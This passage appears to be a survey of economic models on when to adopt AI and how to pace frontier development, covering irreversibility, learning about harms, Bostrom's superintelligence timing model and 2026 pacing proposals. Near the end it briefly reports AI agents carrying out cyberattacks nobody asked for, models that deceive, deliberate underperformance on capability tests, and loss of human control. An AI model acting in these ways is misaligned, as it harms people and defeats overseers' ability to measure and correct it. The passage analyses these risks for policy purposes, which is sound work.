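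The result for large damage depends heavily on the damage being permanent. In this model, a stuck sector stays stuck forever and its damage keeps growing, so raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent multiplies the present value of that damage by seven. The sector with damage of three times output should then adopt after 48 years if the new technology grows fast and 35 if it grows slowly. If a stuck sector could get out after 20 years, those dates would fall to about 10 and 19 years, and faster growth would no longer delay adoption. How long a harmful use of AI would last may therefore matter more than whether anyone could stop it immediately.

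The other parameters are rough too. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial risk at twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts on existential risk, and they stress how uncertain all the values are. The figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as showing that long delays can be right under assumptions that are not absurd.

Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Spreading disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. Taxing AI use at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on having no regulation by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring high-damage sectors from adopting until a set date. The government would need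 some idea of which sectors belong in each group.

### If harms show only in use

In that model, an economy that adopts nothing learns as much as one that adopts AI everywhere. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows only through use. Society chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1 in the first of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. Under learning by doing, if AI is harmful, society finds this out before the second period with probability x, so the chance of discovery rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

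With b = 1, d = 4, μ = 0.2 and a discount factor β of 0.9, society should adopt fully at once if it can reverse adoption. The first period is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average. The second is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because society carries on only if AI has proved harmless. The total is 0.92.

Full adoption can be right even if society expects to lose by it in the first period, because of what it will learn. It is worthwhile when b − μd + β(1 − μ)b is positive, that is, when

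μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

With these numbers the threshold is about 0.39, whereas a society that expected to learn nothing should adopt only if μ were below 0.25. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the threshold at 0.61, but the draft's own proof leads to the formula above.)

Now suppose that society can never reduce adoption once it has happened, and that b is greater than μd, so that adoption looks worthwhile on present evidence. A first-period level of x is then worth

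(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term is the value of adopting x now and the rest later, without learning anything. The second is the value of learning. With probability μx, early use reveals harm, and society then avoids a net loss of d − b on the part it has not yet adopted, 1 − x. This term is largest when x is one half, since more adoption teaches more but leaves less to decide. The best level is

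x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b)),

or full adoption if the formula gives more than 1. Here it gives about 0.69. (The draft prints a different formula, which gives 0.94 and does not maximise the draft's own expression for welfare.) Adopting at 69 per cent is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting a period and learning nothing.

The table compares these results with a case in which a laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of discovering any harm during the first period, whether or not anyone uses AI.

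| How society learns | Best first step if adoption is reversible | Best first step if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | Adopt fully (worth 0.38) | Adopt fully (0.38) |
| Only through use | Adopt fully (0.92) | Adopt 69% (0.43) |
| Only in the laboratory | Adopt fully (0.65) | Wait (0.45) |

With these numbers, complete delay is best only if adoption is irreversible and the laboratory has at least a 37 per cent chance of finding the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, concludes that there is no reason to delay when harms show only in use. That is true in the reversible column, but in the irreversible column society should still hold back almost a third of its adoption. The abstract of the version published in 2025 more carefully describes the case for speed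 as stronger when people can reverse adoption.

A problem with this approach is that a society following it would be least cautious about the harms that take longest to notice. If full use had only a 50 per cent chance of revealing harm within the first period, the best irreversible level would rise from 69 to 87 per cent. AI would be no safer, but holding back would be less worthwhile because it would bring less information.

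Gans expects laboratories to work well for products that behave in use much as they do in tests, such as drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI, for example, may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but it may eventually give them new ways to learn, which a short trial could miss. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

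### Testing on a few people first

Learning by doing may not require large-scale use. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, so a trial on 5 per cent of the population has a 5 per cent chance of discovering it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the first users reveal more than later ones. A small test, which they call beta testing, can then be worthwhile even for a system too risky to release to everybody.

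The best test size depends on the ratio of the expected later gain from the information to the net loss from giving one more person access now. Suppose that testing on a tenth of the population would reveal the harm for certain, and that testing on a quarter as many people would reveal it half the time. The best test then covers 2.5 per cent of the population if the ratio is 0.1, and the full 10 per cent if it is 0.2. Developers bear only part of the harm and, in this model, are more optimistic about it, so they tend to see a higher ratio than society does and test on too many people.

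Making developers pay for any damage would solve this if everyone agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead. A regulator could correct for optimism by charging optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage procedure that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first either allows release or requires a limited test. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

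They point out that firms sometimes restrict release voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model. But they assume that a developer can withdraw a system after the first period. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, which also makes testing worthless. They leave out the important case where a developer can stop a small test but cannot recall a full release. Testing first would then be worth more than in their model, because a developer that skipped the test would give up the later choice.

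### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale back down. The firm learns about the technology both by scaling up and as time passes. Some evidence needs both, such as a side effect that becomes visible only after people have used a system widely for several years.

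The earlier example shows why a mixture helps. Suppose that adoption is irreversible, that use can reveal harm, as in Gans's model, and that a laboratory also has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. The best first-period adoption level is then about 37 per cent, and the plan is worth 0.49, compared with 0.43 for relying on use alone and 0.45 for waiting for the laboratory. Society should adopt fully in the second period if no harm appears, and otherwise stop at 37 per cent.

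An *adaptive speed limit* turns such a plan into a rule for firms. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. It then forbids firms to go further, but charges them nothing for going up to the limit. The limit changes with the evidence. In the example, it would start at 37 per cent and later either rise to 100 per cent or stay at 37. The limit would restrain a firm that bore only half the damage, because such a firm would want to adopt fully at once.

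The first of Koh and Sanguanmoo's two theorems concerns a regulator who doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how it weighs gains against harms. No rule gives this regulator a better expected result in the worst case than a limit with no tax below it. Part of the reason is that firms may know more than the regulator. In the model, a firm always cares relatively less about harm than society does, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have seen evidence that would worry society too. The regulator should leave it free to act on that evidence, because a tax below the limit could distort its response.

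Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule, which matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give way later may change its behaviour now. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well no matter what the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and gives the best guarantee.

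A hard limit also protects against a danger that *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) identifies in an earlier model where the firm learns only by doing. If a technology's harms are rare but extreme, each step without a disaster makes the firm slightly more optimistic, perhaps just enough to take another step that society would not want. Under a simple tax, this can continue until the expected losses are enormous.

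Both theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the technology is either beneficial or harmful, that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the firm's preferences always lean towards going further. A firm that was too cautious would need encouragement, which a speed limit cannot give. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and enforce the limit. Even then, the policy with the best worst-case guarantee may be a poor choice on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

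### Why a firm might run a pilot

A single firm faces a similar choice even when its use of AI endangers nobody else. A system it installs today may soon be out of date, but if it waits, it does not learn how to use AI in its own work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. The pilot costs a small sum and earns nothing directly, but it builds skills, such as preparing data and checking outputs, that make later deployment more profitable.

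In Tewari's main example, deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the quality of the AI available is 1 today and 1.8 on average next period. A system deployed now will capture only part of that improvement without expensive rebuilding. If it captures 20 per cent, deployment is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot is worth 0.117, so the pilot is the best choice. The firm could pay up to about 0.22 for the pilot before waiting became better. If the system captures 80 per cent, deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice.

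Faster progress can strengthen the case for a pilot. If expected quality next period rises to 2.4, the pilot becomes worth 0.726, while immediate deployment is worth only 0.016 if the installed system captures 20 per cent of the improvement. The system must now capture about 73 per cent for immediate deployment to be best, up from 48 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can justify delay, but because it increases damage rather than because it makes today's system obsolete.

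Pilots are worth little if the lessons apply only to one model or supplier. Tewari assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn, and that easily upgraded systems cost no more than others. The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. Even if a company learns from a pilot how to use AI profitably, a regulator may not learn whether widespread use is safe.

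### Can people go back?

Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as their example of irreversible adoption. They suggest that once secondary schools use large language models, it may be impossible to roll back that use, even after it clearly harms learning. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States tried something close to such a rollback.

The New York City Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students up to eighth grade (about age 14), which covers nearly 600,000 pupils (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles went further and restricted access for all students for the school year. Students there aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after some instruction, according to K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators.

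The districts had changed course before. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. Official permission to use AI in schools has therefore been easy to grant and to withdraw.

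Actual use is harder to reverse. The Los Angeles moratorium applies to school devices (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026), so students can still use AI on their own phones. Suppliers have also built generative AI into search engines, presentation software and translation tools (Klein, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above search results, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Days before term began, the New York district had still not made clear which tools its ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

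The bans are also weak evidence against irreversibility because Acemoglu and Lensman's η is the chance of being stuck after a disaster, and neither district was responding to proven harm on that scale. Proof of serious harm might make a ban easier to pass, but by then teachers might also have rebuilt their courses around AI. The districts acted fairly early, when most of the older ways of teaching were still in place, so the bans don't show what would happen after another ten years of use.

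New York is also trying to learn from limited use. Its policy allows five pilots for at most 50,000 high school students, about 5 per cent of enrolment, and a group of teachers, parents, students and experts will report on the pilots and the moratorium. One pilot limits students to 15 minutes a week with a reading tool, and another to 20 minutes a week with a mathematics tool, all under a teacher's supervision. The pilots can show whether careful, occasional use helps older students, but not what daily use at home does to them or how AI affects younger children. While the city waits, pupils who would have benefited from an AI tutor go without one, although it makes exceptions for some students, including those with disabilities and those still learning English.

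Even withdrawing AI completely may not restore the earlier position if people have lost skills in the meantime. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, the share was 22.4 per cent in examinations without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also did not test whether practice would restore the doctors' skill.

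Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves this out by assuming that a sector that switches back gets the old technology at full quality. The omission has little effect on when the model has sectors adopt. For the sector that should adopt in year 36, permanently losing one fifth of the old technology's output would add only about 0.01 to an expected loss of 0.23. The omission would matter more if people had to switch back for ordinary reasons, such as a supplier's failure or a steep price rise, which are much more likely than a disaster.

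A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it overnight, but its customers may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI always had the technical means to remove or restore the model, but dependence among a minority of users delayed the change by about six months. This case is closer to temporary irreversibility than to permanent lock-in, and when irreversibility is temporary, faster progress need not slow adoption.

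## When to launch superintelligence: Bostrom's timing model

Nobody could undo the launch of a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) if it killed everyone, whereas OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days of removing it. But postponing the launch could also lead to deaths that cures found by a superintelligence might have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures both losses in years of life.

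The simplest version of the problem is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

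(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

This calculation counts only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. Extinction is then as bad as the deaths of about eight billion people, and the loss of future generations adds nothing. Bostrom compares the launch to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of an illness. The patient may also be able to wait for a better surgeon.

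### When waiting should stop

Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. Safety research lowers the risk of a fatal launch, so that at time t it is P = p₀e^(−kt), where p₀ is the risk today and k is the speed of progress. A launch at time t gives an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P)/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

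Waiting slightly longer has two benefits: people live through the extra time, and the risk falls at rate kP, which is worth kP/m₁. The cost is that people die at rate m₀ while they wait, and each of them loses an expected (1 − P)/m₁ years. Waiting should stop when the benefits no longer exceed the cost:

1 + kP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch,

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

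Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent. If k is 0.1, P* is 19 per cent, which takes about 9.5 years to reach. If k is 0.7, P* is 3.3 per cent and the wait is about 3.9 years. If k is 0.01, P* is 69 per cent, and the launch should go ahead at once because the risk is already below that.

Bostrom expresses progress in his tables as the annual percentage fall in risk, and 10 per cent corresponds to a k of about 0.105. The table below gives the waits for a starting risk of 50 per cent. The risk at launch follows from the formula above, and each of the last three columns adds one assumption to the column before it.

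| Yearly fall in risk | Wait, basic version | Risk at launch, basic version | Wait with 3% discounting | Life after launch also twice as good | Also with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

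In the basic version, the wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when risk falls by roughly 8 per cent a year. Slower progress makes waiting less worthwhile, and below about 2.4 per cent a year it saves fewer lives than the delay costs. Faster progress lowers the risk that people should accept, but research reaches that level sooner. Very long waits need both slow progress and a very high starting risk. At 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 14.3 years if the risk starts at 80 per cent and 35.5 years if it starts at 99. (The paper also prints 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent, but its formula gives 31.4.)

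The average hides a conflict between people who would benefit from a longer delay and people who would be harmed by it. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom infers that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore shorten the delay. Concern for relatives might not change this much, since people care about their grandparents as well as their grandchildren.

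The basic version also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The total is lower because most people alive today are not yet old. With the actual death rate, the 9.4-year wait would become 15 to 20 years, depending on how fast deaths rise as today's population ages.

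### A valuable delay with nothing to learn

If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching today gives each person 700 expected years of life, and launching after 9.4 years gives about 910. In Traeger's terms, the net present value (NPV) is 660 years, which is the 700 from launching now minus the 40 from never launching. The simple option value is 870 years, which is the 910 from launching at the best later date minus the same 40. Delay therefore adds 210 expected years per person.

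In Bostrom's model, quasi-option value is zero because the risk declines on a schedule that everyone knows in advance. Waiting makes the system safer, but it does not reveal whether the system was already safe. Simple option value still exceeds NPV because safety research keeps lowering the risk.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The 97 per cent threshold is based on counting a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, life after a successful launch is worth only 1.8 times as much as life without one, instead of 35 times. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting therefore lengthens most waits, and can do so by decades when safety progress is slow.

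A better life after launch shortens the best wait instead. If each year would be twice as good, the 11.3-year wait in the table falls to 6.7. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best wait in that case would still be about 3.6 years, because a better future also makes it more important to reach it alive. When the difference in quality is large enough, a higher discount rate also shortens the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

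Bostrom then allows for people who would refuse to stake their remaining life on a coin toss that might double it. Studies in health economics suggest a relative risk aversion, γ, of about 0.26 for years of life. With that value, the best wait before launch rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, when the risk that launching kills everyone is still about 21 per cent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. (Bostrom draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence.) Once AGI exists, researchers can examine it directly and use its abilities in their work, so progress seems likely to be rapid until the easier problems run out.

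In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI arrives, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for the following five years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk is 50 per cent today, it will be about 30 per cent when AGI arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years and launch when the risk is about 15 per cent. Many of the best pauses end exactly when a burst of progress ends, because slower progress raises the level of risk at which it is best to launch.

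Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can bring AGI forward. He uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch. If research before AGI and the five-year stage each lower risk by only 5 per cent a year, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

The advice assumes that a hastily built system offers the same burst of safety progress as one built later, and that a system can do no harm in the laboratory before launch. Both assumptions favour speed. In issue 445 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark writes that critics might compare pausing at the last moment to catching a falling knife. Someone who plans to stop just before launch has to recognise that moment, and may not get a second chance.

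### What safety tests add

None of these phases involves learning in the sense of quasi-option value, because the decision-maker knows the risk at every date, even though it falls at a changing rate. In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk when AGI arrives. It could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Safety research lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker revises the odds after each result and decides whether to launch or keep working.

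*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, compares this policy with the best fixed pause when there are no tests. The table shows two scenarios in which AGI already exists. They differ only in how fast risk falls during the five-year stage after the first 1.3 years.

| Yearly fall in risk during the five-year stage | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Average risk at launch without tests | Average risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
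|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |

The last column is a quasi-option value because it compares waiting with information to waiting without it. Tests mainly prevent premature launches in the first scenario and mainly save time in the second, where the average risk at launch rises slightly because good results allow some systems to launch sooner. Better information can therefore be a reason to act sooner, as in some of the climate models.

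The gain is small, ranging from 0.06 to 3.6 per cent across the eight scenarios. In the first row, waiting without any tests lowers the average risk from 50 to 22.9 per cent, so research contributes far more than the information from tests. But the assumed tests are also few and weak, with only two in the first 1.3 years. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10 or 20 per cent, passing one test raises the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 53 per cent. Better tests would be worth more if the people in charge were willing to act on a bad result.

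### How a pause could do harm

The model assumes that one decision-maker can freely choose the launch date. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that real attempts to delay could go wrong. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Development may move to less careful countries, or continue in secret or under a military exemption. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance dangerously fast when the pause ends.

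Some of these effects would be hard to reverse. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce a pause and keep it afterwards. A short pause might also become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait another few decades.

Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these dangers. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that several of them describe pauses that fail, and so are weak arguments against a pause that works. The objection is fair for the danger that development moves abroad, but a permanent ban or a lasting control apparatus is more likely to result from an enforceable pause than from one that fails.

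Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom put this lead at a few months at most in early 2026, so a longer pause would need enforceable limits on rivals too.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Several readers on LessWrong objected most strongly to leaving out future generations. One pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on any slim chance of living much longer. Jan Kulveit, another critic, argued that even people alive today want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as the survival of the world.

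Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view may be one component of a fuller ethics, and that the implications of each component are worth working out. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The critic replied that caring less about future people is far from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom's answer is a good reason to study the view, but not to base a launch date on it alone.

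Future people can change the answer a great deal. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that maximises humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Binder's condition is that waiting should continue as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, faster than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is δ, the launch should take place when

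P* = δ/(k + δ).

Individual deaths no longer count as a cost of waiting, because other people are born. Suppose again that launch risk starts at 50 per cent and k is 0.1. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait about 39 years, until the launch risk is 1 per cent. In Bostrom's basic version they would wait 9.5 years and accept 19 per cent. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, Binder's condition gives a wait of 17 years and a launch risk of 9 per cent. (Some people favour a long postponement for a different reason, to give humanity time to settle its values.)

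Giving future people only some weight also makes a large difference to the best launch date. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic version of the model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people would wait 8 months and expect to live 1,120 years, while those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and expect to live about 1,008. They can wait this much longer because, near the best date for self-interested people, a somewhat later launch lowers each person's life expectancy only slightly but continues to reduce the risk of extinction.

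### Other medicine, unequal access and footnote 21

Other research might lower death rates before superintelligence arrives, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. In Bostrom's model, if AGI already exists and the risk is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate before launch fell to 1/1,400, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a 3 per cent discount rate, or 14.9 years at 1.5 per cent. Even a credible forecast of such a breakthrough could justify waiting, since most people could expect to live long enough to benefit from a safer launch.

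A reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later) would justify a longer wait. But progress against ageing had been slow, and few people had signed up for cryonics. The objection still stands, because a medical breakthrough is the kind of news that gives waiting a quasi-option value, and the main tables assign it zero probability.

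Another commenter asked whether everyone would receive the new treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years instead of 1,400, and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. If one in a hundred did, the threshold would fall to about 25 per cent. Other readers pointed out that the model has no outcome worse than death, although a badly controlled superintelligence might leave people alive in permanent servitude.

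A different problem comes from footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills. One reader concluded that the go or no-go calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who could rebuild.

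Bostrom replied that the calculation shows when a launch raises life expectancy, but that raising life expectancy does not make the risk acceptable. Deliberately killing a random part of the population may also differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The 97 per cent figure comes from adding up expected years of life, which cannot show who may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

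### If AI makes people richer but not longer-lived

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Jones asks a similar question about income. The paper considers an AI that raises consumption by g = 10 per cent for each year of use but has a yearly chance δ of causing extinction. Society should stop using it when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. In the United States today, that value is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

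If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and how long society should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, society should run it for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5 and society should not use the AI at all.

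Waiting does not make the AI safer in this model, so the model does not determine the best length of a delay. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code missed the best solution in some cases, where the best pause is longer than zero.

Jones and Bostrom reach such different conclusions about tolerable risk mainly because they consider different benefits. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to a life that is already comfortable. With Jones's figures for γ = 2, unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 per cent. If AI also reduces mortality, however, Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking, even for a society that cares about the distant future, because longer lives do not lose their value as extra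 consumption does. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on wealth.

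## Pacing frontier AI under a risk limit and a deadline

Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker who can choose the launch date, but several companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and any company that waits may lose its place to another. In 2026, researchers and company heads proposed ways to slow all the companies together, which they call pacing. Some proposals limit the risk, while others limit the speed of development. Proposals that leave China out must also work within the time China would need to catch up.

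### What the proposals would limit

Four options for the United States appear in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the nonprofit research group published in August 2026:

- Companies stop improving their best models and use all their computing power (compute) to serve outside customers.
- Companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
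- Companies may use an AI model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government caps that risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month.

The group would start with the simplest measures and work towards the risk cap, which it considers the best option if governments can run it competently. A cap slows companies most when AI is most dangerous. The group expects safety research to be most productive then too, because researchers will have more capable AI to help them. But assessors would make subjective judgements under pressure from companies, and a hostile government could use those judgements to punish a company it disliked. The suggested cap is also extremely loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion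 chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but believe the US government could already impose strict pacing. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that no existing statute mentions compute shares or capability caps, and that Congress would take too long to pass one that does.

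The group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, rather than 2030 as in the AI Futures Project's scenario without the delay. Axios' *First look* reports that the extra time is for solving safety problems, making policy and spreading AI across more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, warned that the world would keep building data centres during a long delay, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Under the plan, if the agreement broke down, countries would destroy the data centres built since it was made. The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe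 even if they do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of option value, waiting was worth little until AI had advanced far enough for researchers to learn from it.

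Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable and proposes legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

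In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. The time between steps is for showing that those safeguards are adequate.

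Such limits need a measure of capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested relying partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Companies may try to game any such measure. The AI Futures Project warns that they might deliberately make their models underperform in capability tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

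The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes slowing companies only if automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from that research to new applications or to making it safer. Like the adaptive speed limits described earlier, this rule imposes little burden unless the evidence points to danger.

### Seventeen months of research in a thirty-month window

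In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to keep the delay short enough to stay ahead of a rival. The model starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The transition takes 18 months at full speed. A company's compute doubles every six months, and the company normally uses 50 per cent of it for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers.

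Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. Its hazard rate is

λ = (h + kv)e^(−S),

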